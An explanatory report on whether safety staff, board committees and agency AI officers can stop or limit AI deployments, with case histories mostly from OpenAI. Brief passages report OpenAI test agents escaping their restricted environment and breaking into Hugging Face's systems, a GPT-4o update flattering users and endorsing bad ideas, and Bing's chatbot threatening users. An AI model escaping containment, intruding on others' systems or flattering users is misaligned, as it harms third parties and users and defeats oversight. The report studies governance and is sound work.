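# Can safety-minded insiders in charge of AI deployment actually constrain it?

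## What would count as an insider constraining a deployment?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and government agencies that use it, employ people whose job is partly to hold the organisation back. Some have titles such as head of safety, chief ethics officer or chief responsible AI officer. Others sit on a review committee or on the board. People who worry about what AI could do often seek or accept these posts, hoping their presence will lead to more careful decisions. That hope is plausible but hard to test, largely because it is hard to define success.

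An insider here is an employee or board member whose job is to restrain their own organisation's decisions. Regulators, journalists and independent testers are outsiders, however much influence they have. A deployment decision is a choice to release an AI system, use it internally, widen access to it or put it to a new use.

Many writers and lawmakers use "deployment" more narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of unsettled questions about the most capable ("frontier") models, uses the term for releasing systems as models, applications or services. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. But Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that systems running only inside the company that built them often have fewer safeguards and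 more privileges than public ones. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal research system might execute code on the company's servers and even launch training runs. An insider who controlled launches but had no say over internal use could not constrain such systems. The California law also addresses internal use, by requiring large developers to publish how they review risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house.

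### What the post allows

Insiders hold very different powers. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. To be informed: the insider learns of a launch, and sees the test results, before it happens.
2. To advise: the insider may recommend against a launch, and others may reject the recommendation. A post with nothing beyond this is an advisory role.
3. To delay: the insider can hold a launch until the team meets some condition, or until someone more senior steps in.
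4. To stop: the insider can prevent or halt a deployment without anyone else's agreement. This is stop authority.
5. To control budgets and staff: the insider decides how many people test systems, who they are and who can dismiss them.

A power to delay a release is hard to classify because its strength depends on how long the delay can last. When OpenAI reorganised its safety oversight in 2024, The Decoder reported that a board committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. Such a power is close to a power to stop the release if it has no time limit, but if the delay is limited to two weeks, the company can wait and then release anyway.

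Control over budgets and staff ranks above stop authority because a stop works on one launch at a time, and only on problems that somebody has found. Whoever sets the headcount decides whether anyone looks for them. An executive who cannot overrule a safety officer can still leave that officer with two testers for forty launches. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA's practice for software whose failure could kill astronauts, which is to have it checked by a separate team with its own managers and budget. Here, "independence" means this kind of protection for a post's pay, tenure, budget and access to information. A person can also gain the five powers out of order, for example by having formal authority to stop a launch but never hearing about it.

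Later sections use the same paper's definition of control. Rosenbacke and colleagues define it as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while there is still time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. On stopping the action, the paper says: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it." Accountability matters because an officer who can stop a launch but loses nothing by staying silent has little reason to use that power. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting more review. That interest has no bearing on whether the definition is sound, but it does inform their remedies.

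Most advisory roles fail this strict test. An adviser can still constrain deployment in practice, but only for as long as the chief executive always follows their advice. The definition describes the post itself, not what it achieves or the character of the person who holds it.

Discussions of safety staff often fail to separate a person's commitment to safety from the powers of their post. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above ten per cent, and has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That is good evidence that Hubinger is concerned, but not that Hubinger can halt a launch. A company lawyer who has no special worry about AI, but who has a veto and some personal liability, might halt more of them. If constraining a deployment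 depends on commitment, people who care about safety should take these jobs, but if it depends on the powers of the post, they should first find out what the job allows. Commitment and position may also affect each other. An organisation can appoint a committed critic to blunt the criticism (co-optation), and a committed person can come to find good reasons for choices already made under pressure (rationalization).

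### How a decision can change

The clearest change is a cancelled deployment. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) described several. In October 2020 a Google Cloud ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, because they feared it would learn discrimination from past data. Google's cloud unit had expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's board turned down a client who wanted facial recognition customised to spot fevers and face coverings. A cancellation may not be permanent, though. The Google committee told the sales team that the unit aimed to build credit products someday, once research on bias had caught up.

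Delaying a release or placing limits on it would also count as constraining a deployment. Microsoft did both with software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. Reuters reported that the company's review panel debated the ethics for more than two years, then approved a full release in February 2021 on conditions, including that Microsoft verify the consent of the person whose voice a customer wants to copy.

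Limits include gradual release, restricted access and hosting a model on the developer's own servers. They are the easiest kind of change to give insiders too much credit for. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to general availability in June. Microsoft says it phased the release to limit exposure while the team gathered feedback. But software companies also phase releases for commercial reasons, to find bugs and avoid overloading their servers. A limit is evidence of constraint only if the team would otherwise have launched more widely or sooner.

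Better documentation of an otherwise unchanged launch counts below as transparency, and as constraint only where someone can show that it led to one of the other changes. When Microsoft's teams deploy another company's AI application, they are required to document the remaining risk and the rationale for proceeding. This may help whoever investigates later, but it does not by itself alter what anyone deploys. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that sets out a model's capabilities, limits and test results, though a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through pre-release testing. If an insider had got the card out on time, the public would have known more, but Google might have shipped exactly the same model on the same day.

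### Why the effect is hard to measure

An insider's effect is the difference between what the organisation deployed and what it would have deployed without that insider, but nobody ever observes that alternative.

The obvious substitute, comparing organisations that have such a person with organisations that do not, is open to bias because organisations choose whom they appoint. A company that already means to be careful will tend to hire a careful officer, who then gets credit for the company's existing caution. The bias can also make an officer look less effective than they are. A company that has just had a scandal may hire the most committed person it can find, and the officer's arrival will then coincide with a run of bad launches that were already in development.

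Secrecy makes the problem worse. The public learned of the Google, IBM and Microsoft decisions only because ethics chiefs at the three companies talked to Reuters. Newer law does not fill the gap. California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so a developer that abandons a launch has nothing to report. Developers give a state office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, which are exempt from public records requests. Kwon and Casper note that external release produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal deployment produces none of these. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, also acknowledges a significant information gap.

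Companies that publish numbers tend to report how many reviews they did rather than how the reviews affected launches. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses" (those that could, for example, cause serious injury or affect someone's legal status) and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom work for customers. Microsoft's section on release reviews gives no count of launches that reviewers refused, delayed or changed.

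Even if a company published its refusals, that would help less than one might expect. In an invented example, two safety officers at similar companies each handle 20 launches. Officer A refuses three, all of which the company was about to drop anyway because they had no customers. Officer B refuses none, but spends the months before each review with the engineers, which leads the teams to alter six launches before any formal meeting.

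| Invented example | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches handled | 20 | 20 |
| Launches refused | 3 | 0 |
| Refused launches the company would have dropped anyway | 3 | 0 |
| Launches altered before review because of the officer | 0 | 6 |
| Launches that turned out differently because of the officer | 0 | 6 |

A scores 15% by refusals and 0% by effect, while B scores 0% by refusals and 30% by effect. Ranking them by refusals therefore wrongly puts A ahead of B.

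The example can also separate the effect of the person from the effect of the post. Suppose a less committed officer in B's job, with the same powers and staff, would have secured four of the six changes because engineers expect a review and prepare for it. The post then accounts for four changed launches and B's commitment for two. In a real case, nobody can observe what the less committed officer would have done, and B will sincerely remember securing all six changes.

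The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has something close to B's record outside AI. It rules in secret on government requests to conduct surveillance, and it approved more than 99% of them, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. In the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained that the figure covers only final applications. The government normally sends a near-final draft a week ahead. A court lawyer reads it, calls the government's lawyers with questions and writes an analysis for the judge, and the staff then tell the government which way the judge is leaning. The government can add information, narrow the request or decide not to submit it. From July to September 2013, the court's inquiries or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. James Boasberg, another of the court's judges, later gave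 a figure of about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

So a reviewer who almost never refuses can still change a fifth or a quarter of the requests it receives. The parallel has limits. These judges have a legal power to refuse and were reporting on their own usefulness, and Walton conceded that whether the court alone caused a given change "can be a judgment call". The 24.4% also includes both cases where the court cut back what the government could do and cases where the government merely supplied more information, and some of the latter only made the file thicker. Applicants who expect cuts may also ask for more than they need.

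Rosenbacke and colleagues take a similar view of refusals. Frequent stops may mean a vigilant supervisor or sloppy work upstream, so they would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge. That is a better measure, but it would still miss the changes that teams make unprompted because they can guess what the officer will say. Rosenbacke and colleagues also insist that a stop authority is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Officer B's zero refusals could therefore mean that the officer was so effective upstream that no refusal was necessary, or that the company would have ignored one. The surveillance court suggests why the difference matters even when nobody refuses anything. People take a staff lawyer's phone call seriously there because the judge can say no.

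### What will count as evidence

Comparisons between organisations come first. They compare organisations that have a given post with those that don't, or the same organisations before and after the post's powers changed. No other evidence shows what would have happened otherwise. They suffer from the selection problem, but less so when an outsider decided which organisations got the post, for instance when a legislature imposed it on some and not others. AI companies are few and secretive, so most of these comparisons come from other fields, and each has to be shown to apply to AI companies.

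The next kind of evidence is a documented reversal, in which a record shows a decision heading one way, an insider objecting, and the decision then going the other way. This makes the insider's influence likely but doesn't prove it, because other pressures may have contributed at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the US government was able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading, so a halted release no longer points to someone inside the company. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. The company had also recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Anyone who credits safety staff with the pause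 has to explain why it came as so many of them were leaving. Documented cases also overrepresent open fights, because engineers who quietly fix a launch leave no reversal to document.

Testimony is the most plentiful evidence and the weakest. Serving officers have reason to overstate their influence, and their employers have reason to let them. The people who ran the committees disclosed the vetoes that Reuters reported in 2021, when their companies were facing new regulation and wanted it to be flexible. People who resigned in protest have the opposite incentive, and may remember an organisation as more closed than it was. Still, testimony is often the only account of how a decision was made. It deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a serving ethics chief admits to losing an argument or a disillusioned former employee grants that the veto was real.

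## Who can stop a deployment inside AI companies and government agencies?

At most AI companies, the written rules give the chief executive or other senior executives the final decision on a launch. OpenAI is the main exception, because in 2025 two state attorneys general got the company to agree in writing that a committee of its board could halt a release. The rules for US government agencies require them to end certain uses of AI that fall short of safety standards, unless a designated official signs an exemption.

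### OpenAI

OpenAI decides on launches under a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A launch then goes through four stages:

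1. Staff report on what the model can do and, where it crosses a threshold, on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to launch.
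4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and it has little independence. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can go ahead without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The most it can do to oppose a deployment is find the safeguards inadequate, and the chief executive can reject that finding.

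The committee has a firmer legal basis. In 2024 it shared the power to delay a release with the full board, which left it unclear what the committee could do alone. A year later OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, and they used that leverage to obtain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes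 go to a San Francisco court.

*OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch story, is broadly right that the committee has the final say on releases. On paper, the committee as a body can stop a release, but no single member can.

It is less clear whether the committee must approve each launch or can only step in to stop one. The California agreement promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. If every major launch needs approval, an unconvinced committee can block one by withholding it. If the committee has to intervene, it must learn of the problem and agree to act before the launch date. California receives a copy of the contract, but the public does not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy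 groups that opposed the restructuring, found that OpenAI had disclosed neither the contract nor how it interprets "safety and security". The agreement also leaves a particular gap around internal use, because the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the agreement spells out only a power to halt releases.

The committee's members are less independent than its powers might suggest. In 2024 OpenAI listed them as Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026 (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Both attorneys general required the chair to stay off the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, just before Christiano joined,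 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on that board. The other committee members would therefore be halting releases by a company they help direct.

The company's charter addresses this conflict by requiring directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A court would struggle to establish which considerations had influenced a director. The rule also applies only to directors, while the framework gives the launch decision to the chief executive or a designee, who doesn't have to be a director.

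Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same safety information as the board, so the value of this access depends on what executives tell the board. The nonprofit can also require the company to supply the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. This power comes close to control over staff, which ranks above stop authority. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone is employed to support the committee's part-time members. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

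In November 2025 Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could request delays until the company put certain protections in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back.

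This testimony comes from a serving insider, but it was given under oath and is fairly specific. It also resembles the record of the surveillance court, which changed far more applications by asking questions than by refusing them. However, the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were any safer when released. A request that the company grants without argument also doesn't show what would happen if the company refused.

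### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic gives a designated executive a share of the decision. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revised in 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for deployment. They shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer's listed duties included approving deployments, which suggests the officer could block one. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in 2024. A co-founder is harder to sideline than a hired compliance officer, but also stands to gain a lot of money if the company succeeds.

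Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, cannot stop a launch. It holds a special class of shares that entitles it to elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority of the board. The directors it elects could replace the chief executive, which might change the company's direction over a year or two but would be of little use against a release only days away. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

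The other companies are vaguer about who decides. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies, such as its internal safety councils. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, assigns the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Meta's framework refers to senior decision-makers. xAI's August 2025 framework provides for staff who "own" particular risks but doesn't make clear who could overrule a launch. The table entries for these companies and Anthropic are based on their 2025 documents.

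| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can remove the decider | Is the power to stop known to have been used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee; the board committee can halt a release | The company's board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints and can remove | Two formal requests for delay, according to the committee's chair |
| Anthropic | Internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, a majority of which the Trust may elect | The policy records no use |
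| Google DeepMind | Safety and model teams | "Appropriate" governance bodies | Alphabet's executives and board | The framework records no use; a separate Google Cloud committee refused a project in 2020 |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI reviewers | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Chief executive and board | The framework records no use; an earlier review panel put conditions on voice-copying software |
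| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | The framework records no use |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Unclear | Elon Musk, who controls the company | The framework records no use |

The power to remove the person who decides on deployment is also weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that knows this will be slower to dismiss its chief executive.

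### How the frameworks score on governance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this vagueness by scoring twelve AI companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

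The median score for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For governance that score was 75%, and the 55-point gap was the widest of the four areas they examined. For risk analysis, where much of the science is unsettled, the score was only 39%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by copying each other, without waiting for research.

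The companies scored lowest on having the kind of insider this report is about. Their median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who could make the final decision on major steps, such as pausing development, or veto them.

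These scores measure documents, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Scoring only the frameworks can also miss powers set out elsewhere, such as OpenAI's most important one, which is in an agreement with California. The benchmark is not neutral, because SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, wants companies to adopt this style of risk management, and Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, led the work that supplied the criteria. Still, whether a framework names a risk officer is hard to dispute.

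Companies publish even less about systems they run only for themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither California's law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, and that there is no standard way to report on them. The paper proposes what developers should reveal about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models that do sensitive internal work, but it did not audit what each company withholds. Two of the proposed disclosures bear directly on whether an insider could intervene. One is how long the models run without human steering. The other is what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, since an officer cannot object to a change that no human has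 read.

Their example questions on governance cover prohibited uses, rules for employees, responses to worrying behaviour, reviews of company practice, and who has access to the models. They don't cover who can approve or halt an internal deployment, so a company could answer every question without telling outsiders whether its safety staff can stop one.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

In a March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, the White House's Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Agencies also had to apply minimum safeguards, such as impact assessments, realistic testing and ongoing monitoring, to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. An agency had to stop any use that did not comply by 1 December 2024, unless the agency had an extension or a waiver.

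The chief AI officer could grant the waiver only after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical agency operations. The officer had to track waivers and report each one to the budget office within 30 days, and could revoke a waiver at any time.

An agency has to end a non-compliant use of AI unless its officer signs an exception, whereas OpenAI's committee may have to step in to prevent a launch. The agency rule puts the burden on whoever wants to continue and makes a named person answerable for the exception. But it also means that the officer's most distinctive power is to allow non-compliant uses to continue. The agency as a whole has the duty to end those uses, and an officer who wants to end a compliant one can only try to persuade colleagues.

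The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum kept the officers and the two grounds for a waiver, merged the safety and rights categories into one called "high-impact AI", and gave agencies another year to comply. Officers can also exempt small, time-limited pilots. Both memoranda made the officers responsible for promoting AI as well as managing its risks, but the second emphasized promotion more. Officers have a reason to sign waivers if their success depends on how much AI their agency adopts.

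The officers also have little independence. The agency head designates them and can replace them, and many also hold another post, such as chief information officer. Neither memorandum applies to AI in national security systems, which include some of the most dangerous government uses.

The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of their waivers or state that they have none. An agency that reports none may have brought every system up to standard, classified hardly any as high-impact, or left non-compliant systems running without issuing waivers. To tell these apart, an outsider would also need to know how many high-impact uses the agency had and how many it had ended for non-compliance.

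### Evidence, timing and rewriting the rules

Anyone with the power to stop a deployment depends on other people to report problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They thus decided to keep a dangerous system running, without any launch review. The public does not know whether anyone had told the board committee about the earlier escapes.

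At OpenAI, the people who assess a model's risks work for the executives who decide whether to deploy it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had broken up its preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each area of risk reported to the head of safety. On either account, management chooses how to organise the testers, and it can also dismiss them. In October 2026 three former safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and the advisory group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a disputed case, but if they are right about the fear, the committee will hear less from the remaining staff.

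Outside testers could reduce this dependence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing the company's models and safeguards from within. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

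Executives usually set the launch date as well. OpenAI's advisory group cannot hold up a decision by withholding its recommendation. The committee apparently can hold up a launch, since its requests for data have done so before. But part-time directors who receive test results two days before a launch would have to halt it before they understood the results, which most people are reluctant to do. There is little public information about how much time they get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company classed as Critical for cybersecurity, mentions neither the advisory group nor the committee.

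The person bound by a rule can often change it. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, then the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version committed OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August 2026, after OpenAI had determined that Astra might already have reached the threshold. OpenAI had good reason to specify those safeguards, but it was now writing the standard when a finished or nearly finished product depended on the result. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without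 comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

A company can also choose which of its rules are legally enforceable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, and said the older one remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain argues that the new framework is weaker because it applies mainly to external releases and omits the advisory group's responsibility for judging safeguards, yet it is the only one of the two whose breach exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. If that reading is correct, OpenAI could bypass its advisory group without breaking the law.

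The committee's power to halt releases is harder to remove, because the nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before materially changing it. That requirement still implies that some changes are possible. Federal agencies have no comparable protection against a change of policy. The budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum after about a year, and the deadline for dropping non-compliant systems moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

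## When have safety concerns changed an AI release, and when were they overruled?

Only about ten disputes or decisions over the safety of AI releases are publicly known in any detail, and nearly all of them come from OpenAI. Between 2022 and spring 2025, OpenAI or its partner Microsoft mostly went ahead despite the concerns. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have held models back, usually for weeks or a couple of months. The companies rarely disclose who made the decision, so even when a release clearly changed, it is often unclear whether safety staff caused the change.

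### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Late that year, months before GPT-4 launched, Microsoft tested an early version of it on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that GPT-4 had been used and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

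Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up. Around the same time, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

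The safety board had the formal power to withhold approval, but it could not block a test it didn't know about. According to Kokotajlo, it also did nothing after it found out. Microsoft launched the Bing chatbot widely in February 2023, and limited the length of conversations after some users received threats and declarations of love.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified about the India test in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Campbell did not think the model had been very dangerous, but said that OpenAI needed to set a precedent of following its safety process reliably. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023, gave evidence at the same trial of a second attempt to avoid the process. Murati testified that Altman had said the legal department had excused a new model from the safety board's review. When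 Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, Kwon gave a different account.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more power than the safety board. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and a majority of its six members could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of them dismissed Altman: Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist. In their public statement, they said little beyond that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

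Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's firing only shortly before the public did. It could still press the directors to reverse the decision by offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many of them also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if most of the staff left. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

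In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, relying heavily on material from Murati. The directors had prepared far less for the reaction to the dismissal. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced. He signed the employees' letter three days after the dismissal.

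The directors had the legal power to choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work for it or invest in it. Better preparation might have helped, since they gave employees almost no reasons to side with them, but it might not have been enough while Microsoft was offering every employee a job.

The crisis was not a dispute about whether to release a model. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI, by then under a mostly new board, never released the full report. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two accounts are compatible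 if the directors distrusted Altman partly because of what he told them about safety.

A board that cannot remove a popular chief executive may still be able to delay a model. Employees are unlikely to resign over a launch that slips by a month, even if they would resign over losing their leader and a lucrative share sale. A delay is harder to impose when the chief executive is determined to resist it, because the directors' last resort is then dismissal, which they have already tried once without success.

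### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received this and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Later press reports, citing people who knew the team's work, put its share at 1% to 2%.

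Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times struggled for computing power. In his reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address how much computing power the team had received.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the later figure appears to be a share of what it had when the team was working. If a company with 100 units of computing power promised 20 of them to a safety team and then grew to 500 units, those 20 units would be only 4% of the total. If OpenAI's computing power grew that much, the shortfall was still large, but it was between a half and three-quarters of what the company had promised, rather than nine-tenths or more.

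OpenAI never published a schedule for delivering the computing power or said who was responsible for providing it. The team's leaders were senior, and one sat on the board when the company made the promise, but they still had to ask other executives for the computing power. No launch depended directly on whether they got it, but a team short of computing power finds fewer problems to object to.

### Two launches of GPT-4o

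OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leaders had chosen. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its new tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Another employee, who worked on preparedness, said the team had completed the tests but should not do them that way again.

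The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But the assessment OpenAI published in August 2024 rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", and its safety framework at the time permitted release at that level. More testing time might not have changed the decision. The testers could report risks but could not change the launch date, so they had to finish what they could before it.

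In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to the company, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial tended to like it. Executives chose to launch it on 25 April. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users publicly mocked it and complained.

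The April testers had been right, but OpenAI acted only after millions of users complained. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. That policy would have given the testers a much stronger position.

### An open-weight model and Claude Mythos Preview

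Within three months, OpenAI held back an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the company postponed the release indefinitely in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and that Altman pointed out that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. OpenAI published two open-weight models less than four weeks later, on 5 August.

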